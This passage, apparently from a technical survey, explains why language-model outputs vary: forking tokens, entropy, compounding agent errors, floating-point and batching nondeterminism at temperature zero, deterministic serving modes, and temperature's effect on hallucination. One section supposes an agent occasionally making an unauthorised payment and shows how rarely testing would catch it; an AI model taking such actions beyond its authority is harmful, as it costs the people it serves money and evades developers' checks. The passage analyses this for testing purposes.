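| CoinFlip (yes-or-no puzzles) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (stories with two possible endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

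The two columns measure different things, which is why the CoinFlip row can look contradictory. The test for abrupt changes follows the answer the model gave, while survival also counts the tokens it might have drawn instead. An answer can move steadily toward its conclusion and still pass many points where an unlucky draw would have led to a different one.

With only 30 completions, some apparent forks could be noise. If an answer's true share is 50%, its estimated share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up on more efficient ways to do the analysis, found that with many more completions the curves become smooth at almost every position, but the sudden changes at a few positions remain. This supports the idea that branching is concentrated at a few positions, but it also means that a jump in a small sample needs checking.

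In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They deliberately chose problems with uncertain outcomes, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For every sentence, they compared the final answers of 100 continuations that included it with those of 100 that replaced it, counting only replacements with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer most. Calculations changed it less, apparently because earlier sentences had largely determined which calculations would follow.

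A jump in success after a cut can also come from the experiment's token limit. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut off the reasoning of two small models on 89 maths problems and gave each continuation a fixed number of tokens. When success rises late in the text, the model may have had a breakthrough, or the remaining work may have become short enough to fit. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model passed the test for a partial solution worth far more than a fresh start.

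### Whether high entropy marks a fork

Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use entropy instead. Wang and colleagues call the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens". They include "wait", "however" and "suppose", whereas the lowest-entropy tokens tend to finish a word or a formula. Lowering the temperature only at the forking tokens hurt maths scores more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at the other tokens could produce nonsense. The comparison is uneven, though, because there are four times as many of the other tokens, and most of them have only one sensible option.

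Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the shortcut more directly on 500 competition maths problems. In one solution to each problem, they chose five positions from the 10% with the largest jumps in entropy and five from the 10% with the smallest, then resampled the rest of the solution 16 times from each position. The number of distinct final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 after the large jumps and 0.47 after the small ones. The texts also differed more after the large jumps, with a normalised edit distance of 0.287 against 0.216.

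The gap is real but modest. Seven or eight different answers out of sixteen is still a lot for positions where the choice of token seemed to matter little. One likely reason is that resampling from a position redraws everything after it, including any later forks, so resampling from an unimportant token near the beginning leaves nearly all the important choices still to be made.

High entropy also doesn't show whether a model is choosing between wordings or between lines of reasoning. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), the probability can be split between "company" and "company's" without affecting the reasoning. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens used for planning have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning.

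Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, show exactly how the mixing happens. They divide the vocabulary into connective and formatting tokens on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If s is the total probability of the first group, the entropy at one position is

H = H(s) + s · H(connectives) + (1 − s) · H(content)

The first term is the uncertainty about which group comes next, and the others are the uncertainty within each group. Suppose that at one position s is 0.5, five connectives are equally likely and the content is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08. The total is 0.69 + 0.80 + 0.04, or about 1.54. At a second position, in the middle of a calculation, s is 0.02, only one connective is possible and the content has an entropy of 1.34. The total is about 1.41. The first position ranks higher by total entropy,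 although there is far more uncertainty at the second about what the model will assert.

Papamichalis and Ruane found that connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the high-entropy positions in models with extra maths training or training on a stronger model's reasoning, but at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. They also found that in one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried substantial information about the next content token, so "wait" can change the direction of the reasoning. Overall, the evidence points to runs branching more at some positions than at others, with entropy as a rough guide to where. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* suggests using entropy to pick candidate positions, then substituting tokens there to see what follows.

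### The compounding argument

The multiplication that makes exact repetition unlikely is also used in a well-known argument that agents must fail at long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is below 1%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance that a run succeeds, not the chance that two runs agree. Two runs can differ at the third token and both succeed. The 37% figure also assumes that any error makes the run fail and that the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever came before, and both assumptions are doubtful.

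An agent can notice an error and repair it. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may run the tests, read the error message and fix the line. If 1% of steps contain an error and the agent repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do lasting damage, only 0.1% of steps cause failure, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 90%. If an action is irreversible, the agent may notice the mistake but be unable to undo it.

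Bulut ran four more attempts in each of 148 cases where one to three of the first four had succeeded. After eight attempts, 55 of the cases had between three and five successes. Bulut takes this as evidence against accounts in which reasoning steadily degrades, since many states remain partly solvable. But random slips in the remaining steps could also produce a middling success rate, so the result doesn't rule out compounding errors.

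Steps are not independent either. Suppose an agent never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average success per step is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks because its errors are concentrated in half of them. Dependence can also do harm, since a misread instruction at the start may make every later step wrong, even if the agent carries out each one flawlessly.

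### Testing a constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the argument in a form that data can test. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that length. This is a constant-hazard model, the same mathematics as radioactive decay. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate at length t is

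S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting S to 0.8 gives t = h · log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. For any agent, the longest task it completes 80% of the time should be just under a third as long as the longest task it completes half the time. The model still applies when some failures are repaired, as long as unrepaired failures occur at a steady rate.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, publishes both lengths, which it calls time horizons. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A 50% horizon of 16 hours predicts about 5.2 hours at 80%, well above METR's figure. The gap would be wider if the true 50% horizon were longer than 16 hours.

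Success therefore falls faster at first, and more slowly later, than a single constant failure rate predicts. Agents may become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but differences between tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task. Suppose the agent's half-life is 4.5 hours on half of METR's tasks and 125 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 80% at about 3.1 hours and 50% at 16 hours, close to the published figures. Most failures on short tasks come from the harder half. By 16 hours the agent fails at nearly all of those tasks, so the average can only fall slowly after that. This hypothetical mixture is enough to explain the gap, so the gap alone can't show whether the failure rate changes within a task.

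METR also cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the 50% figure is right at that limit. The comparison is evidence against using one constant rate for all tasks, but it is weak evidence about how much the true curve differs from a constant rate.

### Rare acts over many runs

Someone who runs an agent many times is also more likely to see a harmful act at least once, even if every run is short. If each run has a probability q of including a harmful act, the chance of at least one in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 0.1% per run, this is about 9.5% for 100 runs and 63% for 1,000.

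A developer who tests such an agent 100 times therefore has about a 90% chance of never seeing the act, and would need almost 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This hardly matters if the act is writing a badly worded sentence, but even one unauthorised payment may be unacceptable, and an agent in wide use can make many of them despite a low average rate.

The 63% depends on the runs being independent. Suppose instead that the harmful act happens only when a database has a particular fault, which occurs on one day in a thousand and affects every run that day. If the agent runs 1,000 times a day, the expected number of harmful acts is still one a day, but on 999 days out of 1,000 there are none, and on the remaining day there are 1,000.

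## Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Temperature zero usually means greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. The same prompt can still produce different texts because the model's scores for each token can change slightly between requests.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Adding a very small number to a very large one can therefore lose the small one entirely. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave this example in September 2025, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*:

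(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper sum, 10²⁰ uses up all the available digits, so adding 0.1 changes nothing. In the lower one, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Exact arithmetic would give 0.1 both times. In another demonstration, a short program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

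Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the binary digits after the leading 1. Float16 has 10 such bits and float32 has 23. Between 1 and 2, the numbers bfloat16 can represent are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of this spacing with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the spacing, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. In float32 both orders give the same result.

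A logit is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and the row h used in those products is computed through many layers of similar sums. Changing the order of addition can therefore change the last digits of every logit.

### Other people's requests

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that split a large sum among many threads running at the same time. According to a common explanation, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies by chance, which changes the rounding. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling.

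Thinking Machines argued that this explanation does not identify the real cause. Some GPU programs do add results in order of arrival, but a language model's forward pass normally contains no such step, because GPU libraries can combine partial sums efficiently in a fixed order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce the same outputs.

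In practice, a server handles requests in batches to make much better use of the chip, and the set of requests keeps changing. The software splits up its sums according to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. This was an extreme example, with numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 and products as large as a million. Repeating either calculation gave the same result each time.

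The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The content of their requests doesn't affect the user's answer, but the number of requests changes the order of addition. The operator can fairly call the server deterministic because they see the whole batch, while a user who controls only one request sees answers vary for no visible reason. This happens on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips as well as on GPUs.

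### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Software is batch-invariant if it computes identical numbers for a request regardless of what else is in the batch. Operations that treat each number separately usually have this property. Differences between batches come from three operations that add numbers together.

Normalisation rescales each token's row of numbers to keep the values in a manageable range. To do this, the software adds up the squares of the numbers in the row. When the batch has plenty of rows, each of the GPU's processing units, or cores, can handle whole rows by itself, always in the same order. This would leave some cores idle if there were only a few rows, so fast software then splits each row among several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes how the row's sum rounds.

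In matrix multiplication, the software divides the table of results into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 results makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the software may also split each sum between cores. Small batches can also lead it to use different hardware instructions, which add numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant version uses one method for every batch size, even when another would be faster.

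Attention is harder, because its sums run over all the earlier tokens of the text. Servers keep intermediate results for those tokens in the key-value cache, and may process a long prompt all at once or in several pieces. Suppose the software works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 together takes four. The order of addition can therefore change even when the number of requests stays the same.

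To prevent this, batch-invariant attention lays out cached and new tokens the same way every time and cuts them into pieces of a fixed size. If each piece holds 256 tokens, a cache of 1,000 always becomes three full pieces and one of 232. Ordinary software instead chooses the number of pieces that best fills the chip at that moment.

Large models need several GPUs, so the partial results from each GPU must also be added together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that a common method adds them in an order that depends on the request's position in the batch.

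### When a token flips

Most rounding differences have no effect on greedy decoding. If no logit changes by more than ε, another token can overtake the leading one only if the lead was less than 2ε. In the toy support model, `lookup_order` led by 1.15, far more than rounding would normally change the lead.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so most of the branching happened later.

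With batch-invariant code, which keeps the order of addition the same across batches, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the variation. But the test covered only one prompt and one model, so 80 different texts in 1,000 replies is not a general rate.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how close two logits have to be for batching to change the top token. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, processed passages of text, and its top token was recorded at 32,640 positions. It processed each passage alone, then alone again as a control, then in a batch of 32. The top token never changed in the control. Batching changed it at 62 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. Such near ties made up 4.3% of positions, and batching changed the top token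 in only 4.4% of them.

That run used float16. A further test compared three formats on the same number of positions.

| Format | Bits for digits | Smallest non-zero change in the gap | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The float16 count fell from 62 to 45, probably because the runs used different GPUs. Float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, which makes the steps between representable numbers eight times finer, and the smallest change was also exactly eight times smaller. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so two tokens whose exact logits differ by less than that can easily tie or change places. The 0.05 limit therefore doesn't apply to other formats. In a later test with bfloat16, flips occurred at gaps of up to 0.5 before any training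 to prevent them.

Finding no flips in 32,640 positions doesn't prove that float32 has none. If positions are independent, a true rate of about one in 11,000 would still produce that result 5% of the time.

The effect of batch size can also disappear at certain text lengths. In bfloat16, with 384-token passages, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512-token passages, none of the batch sizes tested changed anything, so someone who tested only that length would conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

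If each token independently has a 0.19% chance of flipping, the chance that a 500-token text has no flips is 0.9981⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. At the bfloat16 rate of 0.98%, that chance is under 1%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, since some prompts lead to many near ties and others to few. Another of the paper's experiments allows a rough check. The researchers counted 197 flips in 256 maths answers, an average of 0.77 per answer. If flips were independent, about 46% of answers would have none and 54% would diverge. In the experiment, 53.8% diverged.

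Much of this evidence comes from very small models, but larger ones seem to flip at similar or somewhat higher rates. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in bfloat16 on maths and coding tasks, and found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. It counted steps only up to the first difference between two texts, because after that the model is continuing a different text. In four of the five models, the replacement was always one of the top three tokens. In the fifth, a DeepSeek reasoning model, about 10% of replacements came from outside the top 50, which a simple near tie can't explain.

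A long text seems riskier mainly because it contains more near ties. Chu and colleagues compared the key-value cache of a batched run with that of a reference run and found that the difference stayed small and steady until the first flip, when it jumped more than fortyfold in Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that small errors accumulate as a text grows. Slow accumulation remains possible over very long texts, because most of Chu and colleagues' tests stopped at 1,024 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 32,768.

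Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of comparing output text. They ran four models on four kinds of chip, 50 times in each setting. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because of softmax. At T = 1, a small change δ in one logit changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.0625, a probability of 0.637 changes by 1.4 percentage points, while a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.06.

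When the decoder samples, a shift of a point or so usually matters much less than the random draw. The shifts were also similar in size across four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that some models flip more often than others mainly because they have more near ties.

### From flips to test scores

Yuan and colleagues tested how much flips change results and not just wording. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

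DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, varied most. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard maths problems, the standard deviation of its score across the twelve settings was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and 5.74 in float16. In float32 the score didn't change. The bfloat16 figure is about the same as the standard deviation of the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, which is 9.1 points. Twelve settings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but one greedy run of this model was a very noisy measure of its ability.

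Answer length also varied, with a standard deviation across the settings of about 9,200 tokens for a typical problem in bfloat16. The two models without long reasoning varied less, with standard deviations below 2 points in score and roughly 120 to 210 tokens in length.

On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the text of a model's answers can diverge while its average score stays fairly stable. In bfloat16, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point between settings, but its score had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Gains and losses cancel out more fully when there are more problems. In float32, 2.2% of the answers still diverged, so higher precision makes divergence rare but doesn't eliminate it.

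Yuan and colleagues recommend either running greedy tests in float32 or averaging many sampled runs. Averages over sampled answers were far easier to reproduce than a single answer at temperature zero. When they sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem in bfloat16, the same reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across six settings.

Researchers had documented the problem before the role of batch size was widely known. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. In one set-up, GPT-4o's wording varied across the ten runs on every college maths question, and it chose the same option all ten times on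 only half of them.

The paper also reports a gap of more than 70 points for one model. This is the difference between a hypothetical run made of the model's best answer to every question and one made of its worst. No two actual runs differed by that much. Longer answers were less stable, as expected, because each additional token is another chance for the answer to change.

Atil and colleagues used hosted models, so they could only guess at the cause. They also ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs, without batching or the other techniques that servers use to save time, and its results were repeatable. This fits the later explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of batching from that of the other techniques.

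### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, near ties also occur inside the forward pass, where a router picks the highest-scoring sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. If two experts have almost the same score, rounding can change which one processes the token, and the resulting numbers can then differ by much more than their last digits.

Traffic also affects a mixture-of-experts model in a second way. The software groups the tokens in a batch by expert and processes each group together, so the size of each group depends on where other users' tokens went. These groups would vary in size even if the server always handled 32 requests at a time. *Beyond Routing* (2026) reports that regrouping changes the shapes of the matrices and causes small but consequential discrepancies, so it used a batch size of one for its exact comparisons.

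The best evidence that rounding can change the choice between near-tied experts comes from training. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that divided the same work among processors in different ways. The smallest rounding differences switched near-tied experts, and the runs drifted apart at every level of precision, although the finished models were equally good. In training, the weights also diverge, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to a frozen model. *Variational Routing* (2026) found that adding a little random noise to the router's input sharply changed which experts it chose, but such noise may be much larger than rounding error.

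In the tests by Atil and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral gave the least consistent answers on seven of the eight tasks when the prompts included worked examples. Mixtral also differed from the other models in accuracy, training and answer length, so the comparison can't show how much of the inconsistency came from routing.

Expert routing doesn't need a separate fix if the arithmetic before it is repeatable. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and all 1,000 of its replies were identical when it ran with batch-invariant code.

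### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines timed its batch-invariant code on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The new code took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement to attention, which is 62% longer than the standard software. The company had made little effort to optimise the new code.

Gond and colleagues measured the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, on newer GPUs. The mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on a fixed set of requests. The loss was greater in a small live batch. Ten ordinary requests ran at 845 tokens per second in total, and eleven ran at 931. When the eleventh needed a repeatable answer, the total fell to 415, because the mode applies to every request on the server and all eleven had to use the slower code.

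The LLM-42 system lets the server write tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. It relies on most GPU routines giving the same result for a batch of the same shape. The checking pass always handles a fixed number of tokens, so it is repeatable even though the original pass wasn't. If a token fails the check, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. In the example with eleven requests, the total stayed at 911 tokens per second because only one request needed checking.

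Chu and colleagues go further and check only near ties. Their system, MarginGate, repeats a step only when the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. They compared several methods on one type of GPU with a batch of eight, and the table shows how much longer each took than ordinary bfloat16. LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in float32.

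| Model | LayerCast | LLM-42 | MarginGate | Steps MarginGate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 133.4% | 69.9% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354.3% | 64.6% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 346.9% | 50.7% | 49.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 373.6% | 47.5% | 23.9% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 345.1% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 49.5% |

Batch-invariant code more than doubled the time in the same comparison. MarginGate usually added the least time, but with the DeepSeek model it took longer than checking every token. Chu and colleagues also set the threshold by trial and error, choosing the lowest value at which every test answer matched the reference, so a new prompt could still produce a flip that the system misses. LLM-42 did much better in its own designers' tests, but they used different GPUs and a different mix of requests, so percentages from different papers are hard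 to compare.

Running everything in float32 needs no new method, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and time. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full float32, but up to 3.4% of answers still diverged with it.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead runs the forward pass in whole numbers. Adding whole numbers in any order gives the same total, as long as the total fits in the space used to store it, so the choice of experts and the output are both repeatable by design.

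Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead, by penalising near ties during extra training on maths problems. With their recommended setting, the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. Weaker penalties reduced accuracy less, by as little as 1.3 points, which could have been chance, but they also prevented less divergence. A model trained on maths showed no benefit on programming tasks. All the trained models had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, so the effect on larger ones is unknown.

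This training adds no computation when people use the model, but it can't guarantee repeatable answers because it makes near ties less common without reducing the rounding. Some near ties also reflect a real choice between two good words, and in those cases the training makes the model give one word a higher probability than the training text justifies.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

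SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, both offer batch-invariant modes, but operators have to turn them on. In vLLM, they do this with the `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page once listed NVIDIA's H100 generation of GPUs or newer as a requirement for the mode. By June 2026, the page also listed older NVIDIA models, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel chips as supported. According to vLLM, a separate version for Huawei's Ascend chips needs an additional library.

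The mode was still incomplete in August 2026. vLLM's list of planned work, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, included requests for help with speed and with testing more models. It also listed support for two common time-saving methods as desirable additions: prefix caching, which reuses work when several prompts begin with the same text, and speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens for the main model to check.

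Switching on batch-invariant mode doesn't guarantee that it works on a particular machine. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first version of the code on several small models and found that none of them was batch-invariant on their computers. They didn't test the model that vLLM's developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's blog post, describes a test that compared vLLM's output with and without speculative decoding while the mode was on. The test passed on other hardware but sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4. An operator who needs repeatable answers therefore has to test the exact combination of model, software and chip.

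SGLang's mode also covers sampling. The standard function for drawing tokens can give different results in different batches, even with a fixed seed. Gond and colleagues explain that SGLang replaces it with one that derives the random numbers directly from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token. This makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

### From test machines to closed services

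Tests on open models show that changing only the batch can alter the text at temperature zero, and that batch-invariant code can prevent this. The tests don't measure how often the output changes in a commercial service whose model and servers are hidden from users.

The rate depends on many details that only the provider knows. In the small Qwen model, changing the number format reduced the flips from 320 to zero, and changing the length of the passages made the rounding differences appear or disappear. A provider may also spread its model over many GPUs, use formats with fewer than 16 bits, or run a deterministic mode.

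The effect of batch size is unsettled. Fu and colleagues held each batch size fixed while changing the accompanying prompts, and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware and found more variation in smaller batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared batched runs with a model running alone, and found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The three papers measured different things, and none reproduced a live service, where the batch can change at every token.

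Counting how often a service's replies differ isn't enough to work out its flip rate, the chance that rounding changes the model's choice of a given token. Suppose 60% of pairs of 500-token replies differ somewhere. If flips are the only cause and occur independently, the rate is about 0.18% per token. If the model also writes 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply, and differences there carry through to the reply, the same 60% implies a rate of about 0.018%. And if the provider has changed the model or the text surrounding the request, some of the differences have nothing to do with rounding.

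## What changing the temperature does to answers

Experiments that change only the temperature can show whether a different setting gives better answers, which can't be worked out from the softmax formula. These experiments are relevant to four popular claims: that temperature controls creativity, that lower temperatures give more accurate answers, that a temperature of zero prevents a model from making things up, and that a given temperature has the same effect on every model.

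### Creativity

Peeperkorn and colleagues compared stories written at different temperatures in a 2024 paper, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They found only a weak link between temperature and novelty. Higher temperatures also made the stories less coherent.

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) reported that creativity and hallucination (plausible but false output) rise together. The researchers asked several of Meta's Llama models trivia questions with at least three acceptable answers, repeating each question 50 times. When the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, LLaMA 3-8B produced a larger number of distinct correct answers and more wrong ones.

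"Creativity" in that experiment means the number of distinct correct answers, and a hallucination is any wrong answer. Both can rise without anything most people would call imagination, because a higher temperature moves probability from the most likely answer to the others. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives one correct answer 94% of the time, two other correct answers 2% each and a wrong answer 2%, and that each answer is a single token. At T = 0.6, the most likely answer has a probability of 99.5% and the others 0.16% each. Between T = 0.6 and T = 1, the expected number of distinct correct answers in 50 attempts rises from about 1.2 to 2.3, and the error rate rises from 0.16% to 2%.

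Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, tested something closer to ordinary creativity. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks that call for new ideas in ten scientific fields, with ten replies to each task. Other language models graded the replies, and people checked the classifications. A reply counted as a "defective hallucination" if it contained factual or logical errors and no useful new idea, and as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for originality and for value and at least 3 for feasibility. A reply could meet those thresholds without being false, so the second category counts ideas the graders rated highly, whether or not they were false.

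| Model | Defective, T = 1.0 | Defective, T = 0.4 | Intelligent, T = 1.0 | Intelligent, T = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 13.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.6% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.7% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 6.6% |

Lowering the temperature reduced both kinds in all five models, though average originality fell by only 0.03 to 0.11 points on the five-point scale.

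The wording of the prompt mattered more than the temperature. At T = 1.0, a looser prompt that encouraged innovation raised GPT-4o's share of intelligent hallucinations from 9.6% to 18.6% and cut its share of defective ones from 1.3% to 0.5%. Both shares moved in the same directions for the other four models in the table. Intelligent hallucinations can therefore increase without an increase in defective ones, and someone who wants more original ideas should probably change the prompt before the temperature. A higher temperature can still produce more varied answers to the same request.

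### Accuracy

Renze and Guven's often-cited 2024 paper, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found no statistically significant difference in models' accuracy on multiple-choice problems across temperatures from 0 to 1.

Two later experiments on very different tasks also found little effect. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied drug discovery. They had Llama-3.1-8B describe a molecule in English at a temperature between 0.1 and 0.9, then put the description into a second prompt with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV. The descriptions became less factual as the temperature rose, but the scores on the questions stayed within 3% of each other and showed no steady trend. They were highest at 0.1 and 0.5 and slightly lower at 0.3 and 0.9.

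This is weaker evidence about accuracy than it first appears. The temperature applied only to the descriptions, while the final answer was always the more probable of "Yes" and "No". The experiment therefore shows that noisier descriptions did little harm to a greedy answer. The descriptions were also poor even at the default setting, where those from most of the models tested scored below 14% for agreement with reference descriptions. And the model could barely do the task. Without any description, it scored 41.7% on a measure where random guessing gets 50%, so there was little accuracy for a bad temperature to reduce.

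In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) ran Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0 and found no significant difference. They described letters and shapes in words and asked what the combined figure looked like. For example, a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left with a J attached to the bottom makes an umbrella. The model did well on this task, averaging 3.65 out of 5, against 2.85 for people.

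The experiment could still have missed a small effect of temperature. With 60 items and the spread of scores in the paper, a simple comparison of two single runs would need a gap of nearly half a point to reach significance. The experiment did find a clear effect of reasoning effort on this task. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.35 with high effort and 2.04 with minimal effort.

All these results are for temperatures up to 1. Above that, accuracy can collapse, as it did at 1.3 for some of the models La Rosa tested.

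### A confident wrong answer at temperature zero

HIC-Bench is a fair test of whether a lower temperature reduces hallucination, and its results support a modest version of that claim. The defective share fell in all five models. If the share in each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall about 3% of the time.

The size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini's defective hallucinations fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, about five fewer replies in 1,000, which could easily be chance. This was the smallest change in percentage points, though Yang and colleagues call it the most significant. DeepSeek-V3's fall from 3.2% to 1.4% is harder to explain by chance.

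Changing the prompt again had a larger effect. When the prompt included examples of good and bad replies, GPT-4o mini's share of defective replies fell to 0.9%, with the temperature still at 1.0. The system that chose the examples used the same kind of scores as the final grading, so some of this improvement may come from tailoring the replies to the graders' preferences.

None of these tests used a temperature of zero for the answers, but the formula shows why zero can't prevent hallucination. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Turkey and gives "Istanbul" a logit of 3 and "Ankara" a logit of 2. It answers "Istanbul" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, which is greedy decoding, it gives that wrong answer every time.

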